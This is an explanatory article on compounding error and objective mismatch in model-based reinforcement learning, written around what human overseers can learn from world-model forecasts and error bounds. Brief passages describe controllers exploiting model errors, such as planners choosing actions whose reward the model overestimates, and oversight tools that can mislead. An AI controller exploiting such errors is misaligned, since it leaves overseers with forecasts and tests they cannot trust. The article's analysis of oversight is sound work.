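# Compounding error and objective mismatch in model-based reinforcement learning: building controllers that people can understand and oversee

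## What a model-based controller is and what an overseer can ask of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. In model-based reinforcement learning, the program also learns to predict what its actions will do and uses those predictions to decide how to act. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces this idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry models of the world in their heads and use them to try out actions before taking them. Around 1990, Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture turned the proposal into an algorithm that combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in one loop.

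Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup across a table. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the joint angles, the cup's position and how full it is. An action is a command to the motors. After each action the state changes and the arm receives a reward, for example 1 while the cup is standing on its target and 0 otherwise. The controller, also called a policy, is the rule or program that picks an action in each state. It is designed to achieve a high return, which is the total reward over time, usually written r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Their weight fades over roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, called the effective horizon, which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

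A dynamics model is a learned function that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state, or a probability for each possible next state. Given its own prediction and another action, it predicts the state after that. A chain of these predictions is called a rollout, and the number of steps in it is its horizon. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves "trajectory" for what happened in the real environment and "rollout" for what a model generated. This distinction is worth adopting for anyone who has to judge a model's predictions against what happened.

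A robot with a camera receives pictures, not the state itself, so its model, now usually called a world model, has extra parts. An encoder compresses each picture into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation. The dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the last one, and a decoder, if there is one, turns latent states back into pictures. The individual numbers in a latent state need not represent anything a person could name, such as how full the cup is.

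### The learning loop

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as a repeated loop of acting in the environment, storing what happened, updating the model and updating the policy. PlaNet, the controller introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018), is one example. It begins with five episodes of random actions in a simulated task, such as making a figure stand up and walk, with camera images as its only input. It fits the model to those recordings for 100 update steps. Then it uses the partly trained model to plan its actions for one more episode, adds the new recording to the stored ones, and resumes fitting. It also adds a little random noise to its actions to keep the recordings varied.

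The loop needs its planning step. When Hafner and colleagues collected data with random actions only, results fell on all six tasks, and three of them needed the planner's own data. A figure that moves at random, for example, never produces a recording of walking. This is a problem for an overseer, the person who must approve, correct or stop the controller, because the data are densest in situations the controller has brought about and thin in those it has avoided. Each turn of the loop also changes both the model and the controller, so approval of one version does not carry over to the next.

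### Two ways of using the model

One way is to search for a good action at the moment of acting. PlaNet's search procedure, or planner, is the cross-entropy method. It samples 1,000 random sequences of 12 actions each, runs them through the model, and adds up the predicted rewards for each. It then shifts and narrows the sampling distribution to fit the 100 best sequences and samples again. After ten rounds, the controller carries out the first action of the average sequence, observes the result, and starts a new search. Each decision takes 120,000 single-step predictions. This is practical because the planner uses only latent states; the decoder helps train the model but isn't used in planning. To see the chosen plan, a person has to run it through the model again and decode the predicted states into images. Because the plan is an average, the planner may never have tried that exact sequence.

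The same approach runs on real hardware. In Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the user gives a robot arm a photograph of the desired result instead of a reward, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted latent state is closest to that of the photograph. Planning is slow, however. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that this system needs about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a planner that generates images under comparable conditions. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger model and spreads the search over several processors, which reduces the time to several seconds for a multi-step plan. An engineer would call this delay a defect, but an overseer might not, because a pause before each movement leaves time to check what comes next.

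The other way is to train a policy on the model's rollouts beforehand and then let it act without further planning. Dreamer, PlaNet's successor, is the standard example. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes its third generation, which handled more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. It has a world model, an "actor" that picks actions, and a "critic" that estimates the expected return from a given latent state. In training, the actor and the world model generate a 16-step rollout from a recorded situation, the critic estimates the return after those steps, and the actor shifts towards actions that turned out better than the critic had estimated. Dreamer's discount factor is 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. If reward arrived at a steady rate, the 16 steps of a rollout would hold only about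 5 percent of the discounted total. The rest would come from the critic's estimate, which nobody can break down into predicted events.

Once trained, Dreamer's actor works "without lookahead". It maps the current latent state directly to an action, so it produces no candidate futures for an overseer to inspect. An overseer who wants a forecast has to run the model separately, with the actor supplying the actions.

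Dreamer 4, presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), goes further and trains without any interaction with the game. It learns the world model from 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, fits a policy and a reward predictor to the same recordings, and then improves the policy on rollouts generated by the world model. The resulting policy made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of hour-long episodes and found diamonds in 0.7 percent, the first time a policy trained without playing the game had found them. The motive is safety, since running a partly trained policy on a physical robot is often dangerous. But if a policy never acts in the real environment during training, it doesn't encounter the model's mistakes until deployment.

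Model-free reinforcement learning adjusts the policy directly from what happened in the environment, without a dynamics model. This avoids the model's prediction errors but requires far more experience. The model-free method D4PG took 100,000 episodes to reach results that PlaNet roughly matched on most of the six tasks within 1,000. Model-free learning also ties what it learns to one task, whereas a dynamics model, as Oh points out, can be reused for a new task with a new reward. Most importantly for oversight, a model-free controller can at most give an overseer the value of an action, not a prediction of what will happen next.

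### Four things an overseer may want

An overseer starts from that question and can use the model in four ways: to forecast what the controller is about to do, to predict what would happen if it did something else, to test the controller before deployment, and to justify a veto. These uses require different levels of model quality, and most require a better model than the controller itself needs.

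A planner only needs the model to rank its options correctly. Suppose two ways of carrying the cup would actually earn returns of 10 and 8, and the model predicts 4 and 2. Both predictions are far off, but the planner still picks the better option. However, the correct ranking may depend on events far ahead. Zholus and colleagues found that models trained on two-step rollouts worked well for simulated reaching tasks in which every step can head straight for the goal. With an obstacle in the way, these models became erratic, and a model with 300 million parameters could beat one with a billion. Training on ten-step rollouts made larger models better again, but it also produced sharper images, so the longer rollouts may not fully explain the improvement.

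A forecast needs much more, because the rollouts must be accurate over the whole stretch shown to the overseer and presented in a form that a person can read. Even when the model is good, a replanning controller executes only the first action of its plan and discards the rest, so the later actions in the plan are only a guess at what it will do. The third-generation Dreamer model can produce 45 frames of plausible video from five frames of context, but Hafner and colleagues gave it the true sequence of actions for those 45 frames. In a real forecast the later actions are also unknown, and because they depend on the predicted states, any error in the states affects them too. A readable forecast can also mislead. The decoder in *RoboJEPA* is a separate generative model used only for display, and it adds three of every four video frames to make the motion smooth, so some of what a viewer sees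 played no part in the planning.

Predicting what would happen if a controller did something else can take more than entering a different action into its model. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Oh separates three levels of question: what usually goes with what, what would happen if one intervened, and what would have happened in this very case had one acted differently. A model can do well at the first level and fail at the higher ones. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, criticizes conventional world models because they predict what usually follows an action without having to learn the cause. Oasis, an older world model of Minecraft, shows the problem. When human players tried to build things inside it, they would place a few blocks and large structures that they had never built would appear. The model's predictions matched what usually happens when people place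 blocks, but not what these players had done. In the newer Dreamer 4, players completed 14 of 16 such building tasks, compared with 5 in the larger version of Oasis.

How accurate the answer must be depends on what the overseer wants from it. An overseer who wants to know whether the alternative would have been better needs only a correct ranking, and errors that affect both rollouts equally cancel out. An overseer who wants to know what would have happened needs an accurate rollout of an action that the controller tends not to take, for which data are likely to be scarce. The answer also does not explain why the controller chose as it did. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, observe that a user who asks for a different action already has its result in mind but does not know why the controller didn't take it. They trained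 a second model to run backwards and show what the world would have had to look like for the controller to prefer that action. In a trial with 70 people, those who saw these pictures were significantly better at finding out why a simulated coffee-making robot had failed. The robot's controller was deliberately overfitted to its training world, which probably made the causes of failure more clear-cut than they would be in practice.

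Tests before deployment similarly differ in what they require of the model. Choosing the better of two controllers only requires the model to rank them correctly. Estimating how often a controller will fail requires rollouts that stay accurate for the whole task, which can be very long. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond in Minecraft, while Dreamer 4's world model predicts from only the last 9.6 seconds. Testing a policy inside the model it was trained in is also not an independent check, because the test repeats any model errors the policy learned to exploit.

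To veto a plan, an overseer has to know whether harm is likely on an absolute scale, because even the best-ranked option may be unacceptable. This is a stricter requirement than other uses place on a forecast, and *WhatIf* aims to meet it by bounding the probability of harm for each plan. A veto is the most lenient use in what the forecast must cover, since it has to reach only as far as the moment when stopping is no longer possible and has to be right only about the harmful event. It is doubtful that learned models predict such events well. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that rare faults and safety-critical failures may never appear in the training data. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that a model may have learned that poor visibility goes with collisions and still not show how safety changes as visibility gets worse,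 or where the limits of safe operation lie. Those limits are usually not part of the model, so people have to supply them.

### The claim that such controllers are easier to explain

Wei and colleagues list explainability among the benefits of the model-based approach, along with data efficiency and adaptability. They argue that the model and the policy are separate, so a designer can examine the model to understand the controller's behaviour and perhaps repair it.

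For some uses of a rollout, the claim holds only if the model is right. Suppose the arm spills the cup because the model predicted a gentle stop where there was a jolt. The rollout still explains the decision, and an engineer can find the fault afterwards by comparing the rollout with the recording. But an overseer who saw the same rollout beforehand would have approved the movement. The claim is weaker still for Dreamer, because the actor does not use the model when it acts. A rollout shows what the model predicts will follow from an action, not how the actor chose it. Wei and colleagues also caution that a model trained to support good decisions instead of accurate prediction may be inaccurate in places where this does not harm control, and a designer who "corrects" one of those places may make the controller worse.

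Two problems make it hard to oversee a model-based controller responsibly. The first is compounding error. Each step of a rollout starts from the previous prediction, so small errors can grow, which limits how far ahead anyone can rely on the model. The second is objective mismatch. The model is trained to predict accurately, but the controller needs to make good decisions, and better predictions don't always lead to better decisions. A planner that searches for high predicted reward may even choose actions because the model overestimates their reward. Wei and colleagues treat compounding error as one of the main forms of objective mismatch, but the two have different remedies, and these don't always help both the planner and the overseer. A model can leave out every detail that doesn't affect the ranking of actions and still serve the planner well, but the overseer wanted to see some of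 those details.

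## Measuring and reducing prediction error over many steps

A dynamics model that is slightly wrong at each step may be useless or still only slightly wrong after twenty steps. A few lines of algebra show what determines the outcome.

### How an error passes from one step to the next

Let sₜ be the true state after t steps and ŝₜ the state in the rollout, with the same start and the same actions in both. Write f for the true dynamics and f̂ for the model, leaving the actions out of the notation. The error after one more step has two parts:

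ŝₜ₊₁ − sₜ₊₁ = [f̂(ŝₜ) − f̂(sₜ)] + [f̂(sₜ) − f(sₜ)]

The right-hand bracket is a fresh mistake, which the model would make even from the correct state. Call its largest possible size ε. The left-hand bracket is inherited error: the gap between what the model predicts from the wrong state and what it predicts from the right one. Suppose the model never spreads two states further apart than L times their original distance. L is then its Lipschitz constant, and the inherited part is at most L times the previous error. Writing eₜ for the size of the error,

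eₜ₊₁ ≤ L·eₜ + ε

The rollout starts from the true state, so e₀ = 0, e₁ ≤ ε and e₂ ≤ Lε + ε. After H steps the error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply εH when L = 1. For a one-step error of 0.01, the bound comes to:

| L | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 11.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.07 | 1.87 | 455 |

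At five steps the rows are hard to tell apart, which is one reason we can learn little about a long rollout from a short test. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that long rollouts can amplify small errors very quickly unless the learned dynamics are contractive, meaning they pull nearby states together.

The bound comes from Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), who proved it for stochastic systems in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They measure error as a distance between two probability distributions, roughly the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. They also showed that the error can be split the other way, by considering what the true system would do from the state the model wrongly predicted. This replaces the model's Lipschitz constant with the true system's, so the bound holds with the smaller of the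 two. The bound is tight for deterministic linear systems.

Making a model smoother lowers its Lipschitz constant L, so errors can compound less. Asadi and colleagues found benefits from controlling this constant. But a model smoother than the world makes larger new errors at each step, which raises ε. In the extreme case, a model that predicts the same state whatever happens has L = 0, so its errors never compound, but its predictions are useless.

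*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses a model that predicts the change in state and applies layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal features to a standard size. This architecture prevents any single step from moving the rollout more than a fixed distance, so the rollout's distance from its start grows at most linearly with the number of steps. The limit rules out runaway predictions, but it doesn't guarantee that they stay close to the true states.

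A one-variable example shows both kinds of behaviour. Let the state start at 1 and truly grow by 10 percent per step, so s' = 1.1s, while the model has s' = 1.08s. The first prediction is off by 0.02. After 20 steps the true state is 6.73 and the predicted one 4.66, a gap about a hundred times as large as the first error. Now let the true rule be s' = 0.9s and the model s' = 0.88s. The coefficient is off by the same 0.02, but the error peaks near 0.07 around step 8 or 9 and then shrinks, to 0.044 by step 20, because the true state and the prediction are both heading for zero. (As a share of the true state the error keeps growing in both cases, to 31 and 36 percent at step 20, so the shrinking is a comfort only where absolute size is what counts.)

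The same machine can produce both cases. If a controller subtracts 0.2s at every step, 1.1s becomes 0.9s and 1.08s becomes 0.88s. Whether errors grow therefore depends on the stability of the system and its controller together, so a model that forecasts well under one controller may forecast badly under another.

### What makes errors grow in practice

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested how stability affects compounding error in artificial systems whose stability they could set. Each system had three state variables and one action, and a matrix multiplied the state at every step. The eigenvalues of that matrix, which engineers call poles, correspond to the 1.1 and 0.9 above. If all are smaller than 1 in magnitude, disturbances die out. The researchers gave all three poles the same value, drew the other entries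 of the matrix at random, applied random actions and added a little noise. They then trained neural networks to predict one step ahead, using 100 recorded trajectories for training and another 100 for testing.

With stable poles, the errors quickly settled at a steady level instead of compounding. When the poles were below about 0.25, their exact value hardly mattered. Accuracy fell quickly as the poles approached 1, and beyond 1 the errors diverged so fast that plotting them was impractical.

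These systems also show how pessimistic the bound can be. Their matrices can stretch a difference by a factor of nearly 3 in a single step. With L = 3, the bound permits an error more than a billion times ε after 20 steps, but the errors levelled off when the poles were stable. The Lipschitz constant L measures only the worst stretch in one step, and the effect of applying the same matrix repeatedly depends on its poles, so an engineer can't conclude from L alone that a long rollout will fail.

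Lambert and colleagues then varied other factors one at a time. More system noise raised the error level but did not make rollouts diverge faster. Going from 3 state variables to 81 did make errors compound faster, but mainly because larger random matrices stretch differences more. When they capped the stretching, the starting error still rose with dimension, but the growth rate did not. One-step predictions were most accurate where the training data were dense, which may not be the region that matters for the task. In recordings of robots that a controller was stabilizing, for instance, errors were lower late in each trajectory, when the robot was already close to its target.

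In the linear experiments, the way actions affected the system changed at random from one trajectory to the next, so no model could have learned it. When the experimenters removed the actions' influence, errors fell about a hundredfold. Much of the error in the stable systems therefore came from the unpredictable effects of actions, and it would not have shown up as compounding.

Results were less consistent on three simulated robotic tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, stabilising a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) and reaching with an arm. The height and shape of the error curves varied greatly between tasks, as did the ranking of model types, which included plain networks, probabilistic ensembles, and models that predict the change in state instead of the state itself. Changing how the state was represented helped more reliably. Replacing each joint angle of the arm with its sine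 and cosine, which removes the artificial jump from 360 degrees back to 0, clearly improved accuracy even though it added five variables. The study concludes that the system's dynamics matter more than the choice of model or training settings, which is plausible for the standard one-step training it examined. The remedies described below change the training target, and some of them have much larger effects.

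### Measuring the error of a particular model

Since the result depends so much on the system, somebody has to measure it for each one. Most of the following procedure comes from the methods of Lambert and colleagues:

1. Set aside whole recordings that the model never trained on, and choose many starting points in them.
2. Give the model the true state at each starting point, then only the recorded actions, and store its prediction at every step.
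3. Divide each variable's error by that variable's range, so that metres, degrees and speeds are comparable.
4. At each step, plot the median error across starting points along with upper percentiles, such as the 65th and the 95th.
5. Draw the same curves for a trivial predictor, such as one that repeats the starting state or always predicts zero.

The upper percentiles matter most to an overseer, because a model can have a low median error and still be badly wrong in one rollout in twenty. Averaging over variables can also hide a failure. If eight joint angles are accurate and the tilt of the cup is not, the average looks fine. Plotting each safety-relevant variable by itself avoids this. The horizontal axis should show seconds as well as steps. On recordings from a real 27-gram quadrotor, Lambert and colleagues got clearly better predictions from data at a lower control frequency, where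 the same number of steps covers more time.

Trivial predictors are easy to leave out of an evaluation, but they often compare well with trained models. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, scored models on predicting the cash, subscribers and open issues of a simulated company. Repeating the latest observation scored 90.1 out of 100 one step ahead, against 93.8 for their best model. The gap widened at longer horizons, and after ten steps repetition scored 59.2 and the model 81.7. A purpose-built time-series forecaster did worse than repetition at one, three and five steps.

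Later moments can also be easier or harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the horizon. *SmallWorlds* (2025) tested several world models on simple physical scenes. On a task with a spinning object, the models' errors fell over time, probably because the object came to rest. Wang and colleagues control for this by predicting the same moments from progressively earlier starting points, so that errors at every horizon are measured on the same targets.

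*SkyJEPA* (2026), a study of quadrotor control, uses a "compounding ratio" to isolate the error caused by feeding a model's predictions back into it. The ratio divides the error of a normal rollout by the error of the same model when it receives the true state before every step. A ratio above 1 means that errors are accumulating. The raw errors should be reported alongside the ratio, since a model that predicts single steps badly can still have a low ratio.

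A flat error curve does not by itself show that a model predicts well. Lambert and colleagues found that errors often levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control. In *SmallWorlds*, one model's errors were low at first and later grew exponentially, while the errors of three others changed less with the horizon. The suggested explanation is that the predictions of these three gradually came to reflect how such scenes generally behave rather than the particular situation. If a curve flattens near the trivial predictor's error, the rollout may still look plausible but give the overseer no information about the case at hand.

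Replaying recorded actions can overstate the error in forecasts of a controller that reacts to the state. In the earlier example, the controller subtracts 0.2s at each step. In a replay, the model receives corrections based on the true state rather than the predicted one, and the error reaches 0.50 by step 20, when the true state is only 0.12. If the controller instead reacts to the predicted states inside the rollout, the error is 0.044. Replay is the right test for a fixed sequence of actions. A forecast of what a reacting controller will do should run the controller inside the model and be compared with recordings of that same controller.

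### Training a model on its own predictions

A model is ordinarily trained only on true states, but in a rollout its inputs are its own slightly wrong predictions, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the consequences with Shooter, a small video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that slides from side to side. The model predicts every pixel from the current image alone. It can predict everything perfectly except the bullseyes, because you can't tell from a single image which way they are moving.

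The model with the lowest possible one-step error was useless for planning, even though misplacing the bullseyes should have lost only their bonus points. The first image in its rollout had misplaced bullseyes, so it was an image the game never produces. Given this unfamiliar input, the model made further errors, and within a few steps whole targets tended to vanish.

The remedy is to run the game and the model side by side with the same actions, and to train the model to predict the game's next image from the image the model itself predicted, even when that image is wrong. The model still misplaces the bullseyes but learns to recover from the mistake. In Talvitie's experiment, planning with this model produced a good policy, which standard training had failed to do. There is also theoretical support for the method when the world is deterministic and the rollout's actions don't depend on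 the state. Under those conditions, the error measured from the model's own predictions gives a tighter bound on the error in predicted return than ordinary one-step error does.

A serious limit of this training procedure is that it can give even a perfect model a bad score when the environment is random. Suppose a fair coin lands heads in the world and tails in the rollout. The model then correctly predicts that the coin will stay tails, but the procedure marks this as a mistake. Talvitie points out that this problem affects any method that compares sampled rollouts with what happened in a random environment.

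Training can also go wrong in a deterministic environment. With stationary bullseyes, a perfect model was available, and self-correction did worse than standard training. When a single model trained on its own rollouts up to 15 steps deep, its performance improved and then collapsed. A late rollout image may contain no targets while the true next image contains three, so the model learns that targets can appear from nowhere. Its rollouts then get worse, and training on them degrades the model further. Using a separate model for each step prevents this loop. Keeping the training rollouts short also prevents it in practice, though there is no principled way to choose their length.

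With this method, an overseer can still inspect every intermediate state, but should check the transitions between them carefully, because a model that has learned to jump from a wrong state back to a likely one can be more accurate at step 15 and still predict a physically impossible change in one of the steps leading to it.

### Scoring several steps at once

Talvitie's method takes the wrong state as given and trains only the next prediction. A multi-step loss also adjusts the earlier predictions that led to the wrong state. Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, roll the model forward h steps and minimise

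α₁·(error at step 1) + α₂·(error at step 2) + … + αₕ·(error at step h)

where the weights α add up to 1. Earlier attempts with equal weights had mostly helped only at horizons of two to five steps, and Benechehab and colleagues suspect that the equal weights were to blame.

Their simplest case shows why training on predictions further ahead can help. A quantity shrinks by an unknown factor θ at each step, and a noisy sensor measures it. Dividing the next reading by the starting value gives an estimate of θ that carries all of the sensor's noise. Dividing the reading after that by the starting value estimates θ², and taking the square root reduces the noise. For θ = 0.78 and modest noise, the variance of this second estimate of θ is about 40 percent of the first's. The square root also introduces a bias when the noise is large, but weighting the one-step and two-step losses equally kept most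 of the reduction in variance without a noticeable bias. The benefit thus comes mainly from reducing the effect of noise. In tests where a policy learns from a fixed dataset, one-step models remained strong when the dynamics were deterministic, while multi-step training had the advantage when observations were noisy.

Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, trained the same network with several losses on recordings of a real robot, the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle that has to balance. Standard one-step training gave a median error of 0.005 after one step and 0.371 after 100 steps. Training on 40-step rollouts doubled the one-step error to 0.010 but cut the 100-step error to 0.021. Some of the rollouts stayed accurate for 700 steps.

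Training on longer stretches of data was not enough to achieve this. With the usual logarithmic score, a loss that covered 40 steps but gave the model the true state before each one left the 100-step error at 0.403. On this robot, the model had to be trained on predictions that carried its own earlier errors. In simulation, however, a loss that supplied true states was among the best across 18 systems when it used the continuous ranked probability score. This score compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome and penalises large misses in proportion to their size, whereas the logarithmic score penalises them in proportion to their square. When Brunzema and colleagues combined the logarithmic score with training on rollouts, training broke down on every chaotic system.

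The added expense is small, since training time rises from 1.4 to 3.9 minutes on one graphics processor. The method predicts where the robot will be in 100 steps far better than before, but its forecasts for the next instant are worse, which matters to a person deciding whether to stop the robot. It may be worth keeping a separately trained model for the immediate future. On several simulated systems, the predicted ranges also contained the true outcome less often than those of a rival method. During training, the method treats uncertainty as a single bell curve that widens at each step, which fits poorly when there are two distinct possible outcomes, such as falling left or falling right. Brunzema and colleagues did not test whether the better forecasts improved control.

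### Predicting the whole sequence at once

One way to reduce compounding error is to avoid feeding a model's predictions back into it. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that trains a separate function for each horizon. The function for step 5 takes the true starting state and five actions and predicts the state after the fifth, so no predicted state becomes the input for another prediction. When a policy chooses the actions along the way, the intermediate predictions are used only to choose its next action. A bad prediction can still lead to the wrong action, but it does not directly corrupt the later predicted states.

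Policies that learned with this model matched or outperformed those that learned with a one-step model on cart-pole, a two-link swinging arm and a simulated moon landing, with horizons of up to eight steps. For a horizon of H steps, training in principle takes H times as much computation, but total running time in the experiments less than doubled because rollouts took the same amount of computation. The approach helps only if learning to predict eight steps ahead directly is not much harder than learning to predict one step ahead. That probably becomes doubtful at longer horizons, where there are far more possible action sequences.

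An overseer gets a predicted state for every step, but a different function predicts each one, so the predicted fifth state may not be reachable from the predicted fourth. Some direct models predict only the endpoint, so the overseer has no intermediate states to inspect.

*Diffusion World Model* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) generates all the steps together. Its diffusion model starts from random numbers and repeatedly removes noise until a coherent sequence of states and rewards remains. On nine simulated locomotion tasks with fixed datasets, policies trained with it scored 44 percent higher than those trained with a one-step model. Their returns held up with rollouts of 31 steps, while returns with the one-step model collapsed as rollouts got longer. A transformer, which produces the sequence piece by piece, did clearly worse than the diffusion model, which supports the idea that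 the improvement comes from joint generation. These results measure control performance, not the accuracy of the predicted states.

A more basic problem for oversight is that the model receives the current state, the current action and a target return, but not the later actions. It therefore predicts what might follow if the robot achieves that return, not what will follow if the robot carries out a particular plan. An overseer could look at all 31 states and learn nothing about whether the proposed plan is safe.

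### Latent world models and Hierarchical Forcing

Rollouts in latent states may also accumulate less error. In *SkyJEPA*, a latent model of a quadrotor had a lower compounding ratio over long horizons than a model that predicted the physical state directly, and it added less new error at each step. The latent model may drift less because a compact latent state can leave out details that are hard to predict.

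*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines latent prediction with training on the model's own output, in a method called Hierarchical Forcing. Suppose the model's input is a window of three latent states. It starts with the true states 1, 2 and 3 and predicts the state that follows each one, namely 2, 3 and 4. The window then moves forward by one state, so it contains the true states 2 and 3 and the predicted state 4. After two more moves, it contains only predictions. Training compares all three outputs with the true states at every stage, so the model trains on true inputs, mixed inputs and its own predictions.

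Tang and colleagues compared three versions of the same network on ten unseen recordings of simulated household manipulation. They rolled each version forward for 100 steps and decoded the predicted latent states into images. They measured image quality in decibels, where an increase of 10 decibels means one tenth of the squared error. They also used each version to train a small policy that corrects the actions of a large pretrained policy.

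| Training | Final image (dB) | All images (dB) | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, true inputs only | 15.5 | 18.5 | 61.4% |
| Own predictions, last output scored | 23.8 | 25.7 | 68.0% |
| Hierarchical Forcing | 25.2 | 27.9 | 71.2% |

Most of the gain comes from feeding the model its own predictions. Scoring every output adds a further 3.2 points of task success, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

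The training does little to make the forecasts readable. The decoded images have limited fidelity, and Tang and colleagues use the decoder only as a training aid. When they fed decoded images to the large policy mid-rollout so that it could choose new actions, the results got worse, which they attribute partly to errors in the images. If the images lose information that a robot's policy needs, an overseer looking at the same images will probably miss things too.

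### Textual world models and the planted fact

Wang and colleagues' model reads the history of a text-based environment and describes the current state in words. Given a sequence of planned actions, it then lists in one pass the changes that each action will cause, such as a new cash balance or a moved object. Ordinary program code applies these edits to the description in order, producing a readable state after every action and leaving all other facts unchanged. The model never uses these reconstructed states to start another prediction.

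At ten steps, this method beat a matched model that rewrites its description one action at a time, by 81.7 to 72.2 on the simulated company and by 89.4 to 85.4 on a set of science tasks. In text adventure games, however, a recursive model working directly from the history was well ahead at one step and fell behind only at ten steps or more. The method needs a stronger model to write good examples first. Without them, its average score on the simulated company fell to 61.1, and its ten-step score to 29.0.

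Because the states are text, the researchers could directly test how an error affects later predictions. They inserted a false weekly loss of $5,000 into the description of the company, kept the planned actions the same, and measured how much worse the predictions became. Over horizons of one to ten steps, the step-by-step model's score fell by an average of 11.1 points, and the score of the model with structured edits fell by 1.7. An irrelevant false statement about response times made almost no difference to either model, so the damage came from the content of the error, not from inserting a false statement in itself.

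The result is weaker evidence of compounding than those averages suggest. At a horizon of one step, before either model's predictions had been fed back into it, the step-by-step model already lost 8.0 points and the structured model 3.0, so that part of the gap must have another cause. Over later steps, the step-by-step model's loss stayed between 8 and 14 points, while the structured model's faded to 0.1 by step ten. Training explains some of this difference too. After only its first stage of training, the structured model lost 5.4 points, about half as much as the step-by-step model. The test is therefore better evidence that error persists under recursion than that it grows.

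The loss of only 0.1 points may mean that the model recognised that the planted fact clashed with the rest of the description, but it may also mean that the model gives little weight to such facts at long horizons, whether they are true or false. A second experiment gives some evidence that the model doesn't ignore its input in general. Wang and colleagues split one company history into three futures, with aggressive growth, cost cutting and a control, and checked whether each prediction was closer to the outcome of its own actions than to the other outcomes. Of the models they compared, only the one with structured edits passed. But that experiment varied the actions, not the facts. An overseer who spots an error in the written state will want to correct it and see the forecast change. Testing whether such corrections last would require the reverse experiment, which plants a true fact that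 the model has missed and checks whether its effect is still there ten steps later.

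## Working out how far ahead a model can be trusted

A planner compares predicted returns, so a wrong prediction of where the cup will be does harm only if it makes a predicted return wrong. The simulation lemma uses a model's one-step errors to bound the error in its predicted returns. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the lemma in 2002 in work on exploration, and researchers still use it.

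### The simulation lemma

Fix a policy and compute its expected return twice, once in the real environment and once in the model. Between the two lie mixed runs, which follow the real environment for some number of steps and the model after that. Switching one step later replaces a single modelled transition with a real one, so the expected return changes only by the effect of that transition. These changes, added up over all steps, make up the whole gap. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a formula equivalent to

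predicted return − true return = γ/(1 − γ) × average of Σ [P̂(s′) − P(s′)] · V̂(s′)

Here P(s′) is the true probability that the next state is s′, P̂(s′) is the model's probability for it, and V̂(s′) is the return the model predicts from s′ onwards. The sum is over all possible next states. The average is over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the real environment, with less weight on later ones.

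Nobody can compute this without knowing the real environment, but it yields a bound. No return can exceed Rmax/(1 − γ), where Rmax is the largest reward for one step. Write D for the average L1 error, which adds up the absolute differences between P̂ and P over all next states. Then

error in predicted return ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × Rmax/(1 − γ) × D

The first factor is roughly the number of steps at which something can go wrong, the second is the largest loss one wrong step can cause, and D is the model's typical error. An L1 error of 0.02 means the model puts 1 percent of the probability in the wrong place, because L1 error counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it has been added.

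Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and D is 0.02. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 10 × 10 × 0.02 = 2 and the largest possible return is 10, so the bound is loose but usable. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 100 × 100 × 0.02 = 200, which exceeds the largest possible return of 100, so the bound is uninformative.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call this growth quadratic, while Jiang calls the same growth linear. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 makes the effective horizon ten times as long and raises the bound a hundredfold, from 2 to 200. The largest possible return also rises tenfold, so the bound goes from 20 percent of that return to 200 percent. The growth is therefore linear for someone who can tolerate losing a fixed fraction of performance, but quadratic for someone who considers even one spilled cup serious, however long the robot works.

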